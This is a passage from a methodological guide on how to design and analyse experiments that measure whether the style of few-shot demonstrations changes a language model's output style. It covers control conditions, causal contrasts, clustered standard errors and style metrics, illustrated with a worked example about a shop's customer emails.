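Instead of only "summarise", the shop could write: "Summarise this complaint in two sentences. Give only the problem and the remedy the customer wants." If every prompt includes this instruction, even the zero-shot one, the demonstrations can add much less information about task and format. Wang, Wu and colleagues used the same instruction for every number of demonstrations from 0 to 32. *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024) also kept the instruction fixed while disturbing the word order or punctuation of the demonstrations.

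A detailed instruction affects style too. Asking for two sentences shortens the zero-shot summary, which leaves less room for the demonstrations to shorten it further. Demonstrations that make little difference under the detailed instruction might still make a large one when the prompt says only "summarise". The instruction also can't cover everything a reader could infer from the demonstrations, such as how specific the description of a fault should be.

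A request to imitate the examples makes no sense in a prompt without examples, so the experimenter has to add it to some of the few-shot prompts and leave it out of others. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment of this type on controlling the length of translations. The researchers combined length instructions with sets of demonstrations that either matched the instruction or didn't, and measured the length of the translations relative to the source text. The shop would need four conditions, with each clerk's summaries appearing once with the request "Write like these examples" and once without it. The difference between the outputs for the two clerks would measure requested imitation when the request is present and unrequested imitation when it is absent.

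### Shuffled pairs

Shuffling the three staff summaries keeps every word of the prompt. If the kettle summary is just as curt after the shuffle, the model didn't need correct pairs to become curt. Four of the six possible arrangements leave at least one pair intact, so the experimenter should pick one of the two that move every summary rather than shuffling at random.

Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, tried this and related changes on translation, where outputs are whole sentences. Swapping the translations among the source sentences hurt quality more when there were more examples. Scrambling the words within sentences also broke the link between input and output, but the effect depended on which side they scrambled. For English to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored 34.2 for quality with intact examples, 35.2 with scrambled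 English sentences and 25.5 with scrambled German ones. Seeing just one unrelated German sentence raised an older model's score from 32.3 to 36.1, while one complete example raised it to 39.9. The examples seem to have helped largely by showing what the output should look like.

Shuffling is therefore a weak control for style, since it leaves much of the task information in place, along with the format and vocabulary. It can also confuse a model, especially a large one. On a simpler version of their tasks, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 81.1 per cent with no demonstrations and 57.5 per cent with 32 demonstrations whose answers were shuffled. The 2-billion-parameter version's accuracy hardly changed. If the shop shuffles one clerk's summaries, it should shuffle the other's in the same way, so that any confusion affects both conditions.

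### Order, position and choice of examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same block of five demonstrations at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks and counted how many answers changed when they moved the block from its normal position, which they took to be the start of the user's message. When Qwen 1.5B sorted news articles by topic, moving the block changed up to 45.5 per cent of its answers.

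Summaries were even more sensitive. Cobbina and Zhou counted a summary as changed if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose or fell by more than 0.05. By this standard, nearly all summaries changed when the demonstrations came at the end of the user's message, after the text to summarise. The threshold is low, so many of the changes may have been slight, and word overlap depends on content as well as style. Still, an experimenter who put one clerk's demonstrations before the email and the other clerk's after it could easily mistake an effect of position for one of style.

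Keeping the demonstrations in the same position in every prompt prevents this, but the result may hold only for that position. Similarly, a result from a single order of demonstrations may hold only for that order. Cobbina and Zhou cite earlier work in which reordering the demonstrations alone moved accuracy by about 15 per cent in either direction. The experimenter should use several orders, and the same ones in each condition.

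The choice of demonstrations can matter as much. Wang, Wu and colleagues drew ten sets for each number of demonstrations and used the same ten for every test question. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7 per cent on the leg-counting task, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the sets. Part of this variation came from random sampling of the answers, which is a reason to run each prompt more than once. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) recommends running the same prompt many times, each in a new session with no earlier context, and comparing the resulting distributions. For the shop, one run with one set of three emails would show very little, even if the two clerks' summaries matched well.

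### More of a style without more examples

If the style of the demonstrations affects the output, the effect should grow as more of the demonstrations share that style. To test this, the experimenter can keep the total at eight and vary how many come from source A, from none to eight, with the rest from source B. Adding demonstrations would be a poorer test because each one also lengthens the prompt and adds information about the task. If the sources are two clerks who summarise emails, both should have summarised the same eight emails, so that replacing one clerk's demonstration with the other's changes only the summary.

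Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of different tasks in this way. One prompt had 20 additions answered in digits and 20 each answered in English, French and Spanish words. Llama 3 70B nevertheless gave one kind of answer a probability of 52 per cent and the others between 11 and 22 per cent. A small model that the researchers had trained on artificial tasks followed the proportions in its prompt much more closely. A large model's preference for one kind of answer resembles a default style, so an even mixture of examples from two clerks need not produce a style halfway between them.

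Xiong and colleagues also note that a model tends to settle on one task once it has written the first token. The same could happen with style. If half the summaries are curt and half are in full sentences, their average score will be in the middle even though no single summary scores there. The experimenter should look at the distribution of scores as well as the mean.

The effect may also be far from proportional to the number of informal demonstrations. In the earlier forum-post example, each informal demonstration triples the odds of a forum post and each formal one divides them by three. With eight demonstrations, the probability of a contraction would be 17 per cent with four informal ones, 45 per cent with five and 73 per cent with six. An experimenter who tried only zero, four and eight informal demonstrations would measure 10, 17 and 80 per cent, and would miss that most of the increase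 comes between four and six.

A dose-response curve still doesn't prove that style is the cause, because if clerk A leaves out more facts than clerk B, adding more of A's demonstrations increases omissions along with curtness. The positions of A's demonstrations should vary from prompt to prompt, in case the last few demonstrations have more influence than the others. A mixed set might also suggest to the model that style doesn't matter, so the model may stay closer to its default style than it would with either clerk's demonstrations alone.

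### The conditions side by side

The shop doesn't need all of these conditions. The most useful ones would compare prompts that use each clerk's summaries of the same emails as examples, with the full instruction in every prompt and several sets and orders of examples. The other conditions help rule out particular explanations for a difference between the outputs for the two clerks' examples, or between either of those and the zero-shot outputs.

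| Condition | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random text in place of the demonstrations | Prompt length, instruction, new email | Any longer prompt would have had this effect |
| Same number of demonstrations from a second source | Number, inputs and format of the demonstrations | Having examples at all, or having that many, changed the style |
| Same demonstrations in a neutral style, compared with a version rewritten back | Inputs, facts, order and the rewriter's habits | The source's choice of facts or topics changed the style |
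| Another task, in two different styles | The other task, number and format of the demonstrations | The model learned what this kind of output should contain |
| Full written instruction in every prompt | Stated task and format | The demonstrations only clarified a vague request |
| Request to imitate, present or absent | The demonstrations | The request changed the style, not the examples alone |
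| Shuffled pairs | Every word of the demonstrations | The model needed to see how outputs follow from their inputs |
| Same position and same set of orders in every condition | Arrangement of the prompt | One source's examples had a more influential place |
| Eight demonstrations with a varying share from source A | Number and inputs of the demonstrations | A larger dose worked only because it meant more examples |

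## Defining and estimating the effect of style alone

Suppose the shop now wants a model to reply to its customers. Two clerks have answered the same past emails, one casually ("We've posted your new lid, so it'll be there Friday") and the other formally. The style score is the number of contractions per 100 words in the model's replies. Each control adds another average score, and the experimenter has to decide which differences between the averages measure the effect of style.

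### The contrasts as formulas

Let S(n, s, c, f) be the expected style score of the model's output when the prompt contains n demonstrations with style s, task content c and format f. The expectation averages over new emails, the sets of demonstrations the experimenter might have drawn, and the randomness in the model's sampling. The instruction stays fixed. Prompt length is not a separate variable because the number of demonstrations and their text determine it.

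For clerk A, the zero-shot contrast is

S(n, s_A, c_A, f_A) − S(0)

where S(0) is the expected score without demonstrations. The source contrast between clerks A and B is

S(n, s_A, c, f) − S(n, s_B, c, f)

where c and f have no subscripts because both clerks' demonstrations have the same content and format. If the content differs, the comparison has two parts:

S(n, s_A, c_A, f) − S(n, s_B, c_B, f) = [S(n, s_A, c_A, f) − S(n, s_B, c_A, f)] + [S(n, s_B, c_A, f) − S(n, s_B, c_B, f)]

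Only the style changes in the first bracket, and only the content changes in the second. An experimenter who pastes in each clerk's past replies measures the sum of the two brackets.

### Natural and isolated effects

The content usually does differ, because some properties of text tend to occur together. This is known as aliasing. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) gives the example of optimism, which often comes with positive emotion. It defines a property's natural effect on readers by comparing texts that have the property with texts that lack it, leaving the rest of the text to differ as it usually does between the two groups. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) defines the isolated effect by giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups.

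In a few-shot prompt, the language model is the reader, and the style of its output is the response. Suppose 80 per cent of the casual clerk's past replies are about presents and 20 per cent are about technical faults, and the formal clerk's proportions are reversed. All the demonstrations in any one prompt are about the same topic. The table gives invented scores for the model's replies.

| Topic of the demonstrations | Casual clerk | Formal clerk | Difference |
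|---|---|---|---|
| Presents | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Technical faults | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

With each clerk's usual mix of topics, the casual average is 0.8 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 2.1, or 2.90, and the formal average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.48, so the natural effect is 2.42. If each clerk's demonstrations cover the two topics equally, the averages are 2.6 and 0.6. The isolated effect is then 2.0, and the other 0.42 comes from the difference in topics.

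A shop choosing which clerk's old replies to paste into its prompt needs the natural effect, since it will get that clerk's topics along with the style. The isolated effect is the effect of style by itself. In their earlier paper, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael preferred natural effects, because optimism without positive emotion is so rare that its effect may be hard to interpret.

The isolated effect also varies with the content of the demonstrations. It is 2.3 for demonstrations about presents, 1.7 for those about technical faults and 2.0 for an equal mixture, so an experimenter should report which content the average covers. The experimenter also partly chooses what counts as content. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) have the user decide for each application which parts of a text must stay fixed. In their example, a lecturer can change the tone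 of a university course description but can't change its subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry.

The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of content in it must be possible in both styles. A legal notice, for example, may have no plausible casual version. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael describe a less demanding option that averages only over the content found with the style of interest. In the shop example, we would rewrite the casual clerk's replies formally, but we would not need casual versions of everything the formal clerk wrote.

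Isolating an effect is harder in texts that already exist, because the analyst has to adjust for every other relevant property. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael tested such adjustments on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, so that they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of vocabulary categories they adjusted for from two to nine, their estimates came closer to the truth, but overlap got worse. In a harder test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, every confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. Having both clerks answer the same emails avoids much of this difficulty.

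Mislabelled demonstrations cause a different problem. Suppose the experimenter uses a classifier to sort thousands of old replies into casual and formal ones. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, studied questions such as whether polite complaints get faster responses, and worked out how errors in such labels affect the estimate. If the true effect is the same for all texts, the estimate equals

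true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

where ε₀ is the share of texts labelled casual that are really formal, and ε₁ is the share labelled formal that are really casual. If both are 10 per cent, a true effect of 2.0 shrinks to 1.6. The result requires an adjustment for the rest of the text and a classifier that does better than chance. If the true effect varies between texts, it must at least always have the same sign.

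### Splitting up a zero-shot contrast

Now suppose the two clerks' demonstrations match in topic, and the experimenter also runs three of the other conditions. These scores are invented too.

| Prompt | Contractions per 100 words | Difference from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.0 | – |
| Random text of the same length | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Demonstrations in a neutral style | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Casual demonstrations | 2.6 | +1.6 |
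| Formal demonstrations | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The difference of 1.6 between casual demonstrations and zero-shot prompting splits into three parts. Random text adds 0.1, which is due to length. Neutral demonstrations add another 0.4, which is due to the task information and format that all the demonstrations share. Casual demonstrations add the remaining 1.1, which is due to style.

For the formal demonstrations, the same calculation gives 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.4. Style lowered the score by 0.9, but the shared parts raised it by 0.5, offsetting more than half of that effect. The zero-shot contrasts alone make the casual clerk appear to have four times as much influence as the formal one, although the sizes of their style parts are 1.1 and 0.9. A slightly less formal clerk, with a style part of −0.5, would have a zero-shot contrast of zero and seem to have no influence at all.

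The source contrast is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0. It equals the difference between the two zero-shot contrasts, 1.6 − (−0.4), because the zero-shot score and the shared parts cancel. It also doesn't depend on the neutral demonstrations, which helps because no text is completely neutral. If the "neutral" version were slightly formal, the style parts might be 1.3 and −0.7, but the source contrast would still be 2.0.

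### Testing whether the parts add up

The three parts always sum to 1.6, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. But treating each part as the effect of one property assumes the properties act independently, and they may not. Extra length might change the style score by 0.1 when the added text is random but by 0.3 in real demonstrations, or style might matter less once the task is clear.

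A factorial design can test this by running every combination of two or more factors. The shop could cross the style of the demonstrations with the detail of the instruction:

| Instruction | Neutral demonstrations | Casual demonstrations | Effect of casual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply to this email" | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Detailed instruction | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5. It would be zero if the factors had additive effects. In this invented case it isn't, so the experimenter should report both effects instead of a single "effect of style". Zero-shot prompts can't be part of such a grid because they have no demonstrations whose style could be casual or formal.

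*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a factorial experiment with demonstrations, although it measures accuracy instead of style. Models predicted which of two chatbot responses a particular person would prefer, or whether that person would be neutral. The experiment crossed four types of demonstration with four numbers of demonstrations (1, 2, 4 and 8) and four models. Every demonstration contained one of the person's past judgments, and some types added the person's spoken reasoning, a log of mouse movements and clicks, or both. Twenty-one people judged the responses for helpfulness, and 21 for harmlessness.

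The table gives average accuracy in per cent. As a control, the researchers used demonstrations from other people, keeping the model and the type and number of demonstrations the same.

| Task | No demonstrations | The person's own demonstrations | Own demonstrations, matched items | Other people's demonstrations, matched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 45.2 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| Helpfulness | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 47.1 |

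For helpfulness, the zero-shot contrast is 1.4 points and the source contrast is 4.4. Other people's demonstrations apparently lowered accuracy, and this general harm masked much of the benefit of having the right person's, much as the shared parts masked the formal clerk's effect. The comparison is approximate because the control covered only 84 per cent of the items. The few-shot prompts also included an instruction to replicate the person's judgments, which the zero-shot prompts lacked because they had no person to replicate. This difference affects the zero-shot contrast but not the source contrast.

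Demonstrations with spoken reasoning did best, at 50.5 per cent for harmlessness and 53.7 for helpfulness. Those with mouse logs did worst, at 45.7 and 49.2. Since the logs also lengthened the prompt, length alone doesn't explain why reasoning helped. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations up to four and then levelled off. The only significant interaction was between model and type of demonstration, so the best model depended on what the demonstrations contained. The lack of a significant interaction between type and number is consistent with those two effects adding up but doesn't prove it.

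He et al. drew only one random set of demonstrations for each person in each condition, so when accuracy was low, we can't tell whether the demonstrations were unhelpful or the person was hard to predict. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 3 of the 64 combinations for harmlessness, and none for helpfulness, differed significantly from zero-shot.

*Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025) tried to split the benefit of demonstrations in a different way, by separating their style from their terminology. Templates that conveyed mainly style closed a further 60 per cent of the gap to full demonstrations for legal texts and 75 per cent for medical ones. Deleting the source sentences would not have separated the two, because the remaining translations still show both style and terminology. The scores measured translation quality, so they show how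 useful the style information was, but not how much the model's style changed.

### Why the number of demonstration sets limits precision

An experiment has to estimate these averages from a limited number of outputs, and outputs that share a set of demonstrations aren't independent. For example, a set that includes a reply full of contractions may raise the score of every output generated with it.

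Such differences between sets can be large. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), a single demonstration could greatly improve or greatly harm a model's performance, depending on which example the researchers drew. In *TraceLLM* (2026), researchers ran five random sets five times each on a software engineering task. Some sets did better than zero-shot prompting and others did worse. Both studies measured task performance, but style scores probably vary between sets too.

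Suppose the experimenter draws 10 sets of casual demonstrations and uses each to answer 50 emails, with no email used twice. The scores vary between sets with a variance of 0.2, and the remaining variance between outputs is 1. The variance of the casual average is then

0.2 / 10 + 1 / 500 = 0.022

so its standard error is about 0.15. If the experimenter wrongly treated all 500 outputs as independent, the variance would be 1.2 / 500 and the standard error only 0.05. Adding more emails hardly helps, but adding more sets does:

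| Demonstration sets | Emails per set | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.06 |

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a similar problem in language model tests with several questions about the same passage. On one reading test, the standard error was 1.34 when he allowed for this clustering and 0.44 when he didn't. Running the same prompt many times has limited value for the same reason, since it averages out only the model's random choices. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls this randomness, to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

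Pairing makes the source contrast more precise. If the two clerks' averages come from unrelated sets and emails, the variance of the contrast is 0.022 + 0.022 = 0.044, and its standard error is 0.21. But the clerks can answer the same old emails, so that each casual set has a formal counterpart, and the model can answer the same new emails with both. An old email that invites contractions then tends to raise both scores, and the subtraction removes much of its influence. As Miller shows, the variance of a difference is

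Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so the more the two scores vary together, the more pairing helps. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance. (Miller's own worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives a half.)

If the correlation between paired sets is 0.75 and the correlation between the remaining scores on the same email is 0.5, the variance of the source contrast is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 / 10 + 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 500 = 0.012, and the standard error falls from 0.21 to 0.11. With ten pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.25 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.44 without pairing. A source contrast of 2.0 would be statistically significant with or without pairing, but a contrast of 0.3 would be significant only with it.

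If the experimenter uses every set to answer the same 50 emails, the emails also form clusters. The experimenter can fit a mixed model, a regression in which each set and each email has its own random effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a simple mixed model accounts for clustering in much the same way as Miller's formula. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that the mixed model may also need to let the effect of the condition vary from item to item. Here, the difference between the clerks could vary by email as well as by set.

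Even a mixed model needs enough demonstration sets to estimate how much results vary between them. In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the estimated variance between four prompts was 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. An experimenter with three or four demonstration sets would likewise have little idea how much the choice of set matters.

Some uncertainty remains however many example sets the experimenter draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over items and prompts doesn't remove the influence of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method. Drawing more sets from the same authors doesn't remove the influence of those authors either. A hundred sets from one casual clerk and one formal clerk would measure the difference between those two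 people very precisely, but a claim about casual style in general requires several casual and several formal authors.

### From weakest to strongest evidence

Evidence that style itself caused a change is stronger when the experiment rules out more rival explanations. Five kinds of result, ranked from weakest to strongest, are a zero-shot contrast, a source contrast, a reversal when the sources swap styles, a graded response to dose, and transfer to new tasks. This ranking assumes that each test keeps the controls of the earlier ones. For example, a dose experiment with badly matched content could be less convincing than a careful source contrast.

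The difference between few-shot and zero-shot outputs combines the effects of style and task information. Even a large, precisely measured difference is therefore weak evidence that style has an effect, and a difference near zero is equally weak evidence that it has none, since the two effects may cancel.

A source contrast with matched demonstrations removes the shared parts, but the matching is never perfect, and models also react to wording changes unrelated to the intended property. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9 per cent of a model's answers, while paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1 per cent. They then re-examined a study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect from the edits than from paraphrases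 that changed a similar share of the text. All five were in the smaller model and involved adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamations.

An average style score is less vulnerable to this problem than a count of changed answers, because random increases and decreases tend to cancel, though they may not over a few sets. The shop could reword the casual replies in other casual ways and check that this changes the score much less than switching to the formal clerk does.

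A study could also check outcomes that style shouldn't affect. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call these negative control outcomes. They studied simulated people, whose unstated traits can change with the treatment. For example, a simulated man may become a serious athlete because his health coach uses technical language. To detect such changes, they compared traits across treatments that couldn't affect those traits in a real person, such as race.

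For the shop, the experimenter can measure whether each reply offers a refund. If 40 per cent do so after casual demonstrations and 20 per cent after formal ones, the content has changed as well as the style. The experimenter should test whether the difference is larger than sampling alone would produce. Adding detail to the prompt may hold the content steady, but *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) warns that simulated people then give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

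The next test is to swap the styles by rewriting the casual clerk's replies formally and the formal clerk's replies casually, keeping the facts and topics of each. The difference between the clerks should change sign if style caused it, and stay the same if topic caused all of it. With the clerks' usual topics in the earlier example, the original difference was 2.42. After the swap, the casual clerk's topics in formal style average 0.72 and the formal clerk's topics in casual style average 2.30, a difference of −1.58. The effect of style is half the distance between the two differences, (2.42 + 1.58) / 2 = 2.0, and the effect of topic is half their sum, (2.42 − 1.58) / 2 = 0.42.

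Yang and colleagues use a regression that suits changes in two opposite directions:

Δ = β × d + error

Δ is the change from a baseline score, and d is +1 for one direction and −1 for the other. For the shop, d is +1 for casual demonstrations and −1 for formal ones. With equal numbers of each, β is (1.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.0 with the neutral condition as the baseline and (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.0 with the zero-shot condition. The choice of baseline doesn't change β because the parts shared by both directions cancel. The source contrast is twice β.

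The regression can also detect effects too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The model's answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did with paraphrases, but changing a biography to female consistently lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

Testing for a graded response to dose is more demanding, because the score should keep rising as casual replies replace formal ones, with the total number of demonstrations fixed. A source contrast could come from one unusual reply that appears only in the casual sets. In that case, the score would jump when that reply entered the prompt and otherwise change little. With eight demonstrations and a source contrast of 2.0, each replacement should add 0.25 on average.

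Transfer to new tasks is the strongest evidence of the five. For example, the same two sets of replies might also change the number of contractions in product descriptions, which the model writes from a separate, detailed instruction. As with the stockroom log, task information in the demonstrations could hardly explain the difference. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because the model may have imitated the clerks' style in its replies but treated it as specific to letters to customers.

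## Measuring style apart from content

The worked examples have used contractions per 100 words as the style score. Content can also change that score, as it can any measure of style to some degree. A reply about a broken appliance will probably contain "doesn't" or "won't" whoever writes it, while a reply about a birthday present may contain neither. If one clerk's demonstrations lead the model to write more about faults, the score will rise even if the model writes no more casually than before.

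### Counting words, punctuation and sentence length

The simplest measures count things that nearly every text contains, such as punctuation marks, words per sentence and function words. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for measures of style, includes a list of 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of". Writers need these words whatever their subject, so the counts should depend little on topic. But Mikros and Argiri, cited in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), found that many features that are neutral in theory do vary with topic. For example, a reply that explains how to fit a kettle lid probably uses "you" and "the" more often than one that apologises for a delay.

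Counts often rise and fall together, and grouping them makes the results easier to read. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a standard scheme that combines 67 features into six dimensions. One of these runs from involved (chatty and interactive) to informational. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue, then compared each continuation with the real second part. Since people's style also changes within a text, they scaled the result by the difference between the two human parts:

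b = average(v_human2 − v_model) / SE(v_human2 − v_human1)

Here v is a text's score on one dimension, and SE is the standard error. The scaling matters because the human second parts were on average 1.5 points less involved than the first parts. However, the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, which makes b larger. Researchers can therefore use b to compare models on the same texts, but not to tell how noticeable a shift would be to a reader.

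### Matching two texts

Blevins and colleagues scored how closely a reply matches the previous speaker's turn with a formula from research on human conversation:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the values of one feature in the two texts. "Toaster dead on arrival. Wants replacement." has 6 words. If the model's kettle summary has 18 words, the match in length is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical lengths would score 1. The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so texts of 60 and 180 words would also score 0.5.

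They used the formula for length and for nine classes of function words: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. The formula works badly when a feature is missing from one of the texts. The staff summaries contain no articles, so a kettle summary scores 0 whether it has one article or ten. If neither text has any, the formula divides zero by zero. With texts this short, the shop would do better to compare plain rates.

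A high match alone doesn't show imitation, because any two English texts use "the" at fairly similar rates. Blevins and colleagues therefore needed randomly drawn utterances as a baseline. The shop could take the output's match with the casual clerk's replies and subtract its match with the formal clerk's.

### Distance from an author's profile

Wang and colleagues compared each text with a profile of its target author. They built the profiles from two established feature sets, LIWC, which covers linguistic and psychological cues, and WritePrints, which covers vocabulary and syntax. Their measure was the Mahalanobis distance:

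d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The vector x holds the text's features, μ holds the author's averages, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose the casual clerk averages 3 contractions per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 2. A model's reply with 2 contractions per 100 words and 14 words per sentence is two standard deviations from the clerk's average on both features. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance is √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. If the clerk's replies tend to have fewer contractions when their sentences are longer, with a correlation of −0.6, the distance falls to about 2.2, because the model's reply differs from the average in the same way that the clerk's own replies tend to vary.

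Scoring the author's real texts gives the score to expect from a perfect imitation. In Wang and colleagues' four genres, real texts were closer to their own author's profile than to other authors' profiles between 69 and 82 per cent of the time. An imitation that scores 70 per cent on news does as well as the journalists' real texts.

### How topic gives an author away

Wang and colleagues showed with zero-shot news articles that a classifier can recognise authors by their topics even when the prompt contains no sample of their writing. Their second program, used for verification, matched 93 to 94 per cent of the same articles to the journalist's real article.

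Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much classifiers rely on this shortcut. They trained classifiers to tell English Bible translations apart, and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their overlap parameter is

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which style a text has, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know which passage it is. If two clerks have each answered 100 emails and 40 of those emails are the same, α is 0.4.

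| Overlap in training | Accuracy with no shared passages (per cent) | Accuracy with all passages shared (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| Complete (α = 1) | 87.4 | 86.7 |

Guessing between two translations would be right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier that scored best in ordinary testing had learned almost nothing about style that it could use when the passages were the same. Liu and colleagues also tried to match passages across translations using only the classifiers' internal representations. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time for classifiers trained without overlap and less than 10 per cent for those trained with complete overlap. They tested only one type of classifier, and Bible translations differ less in subject than most writers do.

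### Embeddings trained to ignore content

Style embeddings are models that compute style vectors, placing texts in similar styles close together. Most such models learn from authorship, on the assumption that one person's texts share a style. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, wanted to control content more tightly. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-exact paraphrases for each of 40 features, such as active voice or contractions. They then trained a model on sets of three texts: an anchor, a text with the same style and different content, and a text with a different style. In half the sets, this third text is a paraphrase of the anchor. The training penalises the model unless the anchor is closer to the text that shares its style:

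loss = max(0, ‖anchor − same style‖² − ‖anchor − different style‖² + 0.1)

The final version, StyleDistance, was also trained on an equal amount of real text by known authors. A few of the 40 features, such as positive sentiment, count as content by the definition used here.

One test checks whether a measure rates an anchor sentence as closer to a sentence in the same style about something else or to a paraphrase of the anchor in another style. The score is the percentage of cases in which the same-style sentence is rated closer, so it should be near 100 per cent for a measure that follows style and near zero for one that follows content. The table compares StyleDistance with LUAR, the authorship model that Sawant used and that Gupta and Ishihara adapted, and with the earlier embedding by Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen.

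| Feature | LUAR | Wegmann and colleagues | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 14 | 70 | 72 |
| Complexity | 0 | 27 | 25 |
| Digits for letters ("gr8") | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Contractions | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Emojis | 2 | 7 | 15 |

Even StyleDistance chose the paraphrase 80 per cent of the time when the styles differed in contractions, which a short script can count perfectly. It did detect the contractions, since Patel and colleagues report a score of 100 per cent for them in an easier test, where matching content couldn't skew the result. So StyleDistance may work well for comparing two replies to the same email, but badly for measuring how close a reply is to demonstrations about other emails.

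The best measure of style depends on the task. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 models, and LUAR was the best at finding other texts by the same author, scoring 78 out of 100, while StyleDistance scored 50. But when the task was to put texts in order of style, StyleDistance scored 44, a simple set of feature counts scored 26, and LUAR scored about 20.

Success at separating authors therefore doesn't validate a style measure. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), StyleDistance was best at separating 30 students' posts by author, but an embedding of general meaning also did fairly well, probably because students returned to the same topics. Agreement between measures is weak evidence too. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found an almost perfect correlation between StyleDistance and an authorship embedding, and interpreted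 it as a sign that the authorship embedding mainly captures style. But the correlation could also come partly from content that affects both measures.

### Overlap scores and model judges

ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference text, is a poor measure of style. If the reference is "Kettle lid cracked. Wants refund.", the output "Top broken. Seeks money back." has the same style but scores zero because it shares no words with it. "The kettle lid is cracked and the customer wants a refund" has the wrong style but scores much higher because it contains all five reference words in order. A new style, a new fact or a synonym can each reduce overlap, so a lower score after someone restyles the demonstrations is only indirect evidence that the model adopted the new style. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scores like ROUGE also track human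 judgement poorly for stylistically nuanced writing.

Another option is to ask a language model which of two texts is closer to a given style. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89.9 per cent of labels for short stories, and people agreed with one another on 91.6 per cent. People agreed less about genre, style and tone than about quality. A judge that agrees with people can still confuse style with content, because people may confuse them too.

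The shop needs a measure that can compare two outputs by the same model for the same email, which is particularly hard. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested measures on pairs of texts that one model had written for the same task, with and without style samples. The measures did worse on these pairs than on texts with different content. Human agreement was also lower for style (0.64) than for content (0.78). Model judges aren't necessarily better than small specialised models such as LUAR. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, GPT-5.2 ranked the right author's text first 59 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for LUAR.

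### Measures for code

Bohr's comparison of examples and instructions measured token count, documentation density (the share of functions and classes with a docstring) and functions per file. A script can calculate all three exactly, but they are not independent. Removing docstrings lowers both token count and density. If a model splits one documented function into four and only one of them has a docstring, density falls from 100 to 25 per cent, although the file contains as much documentation as before.

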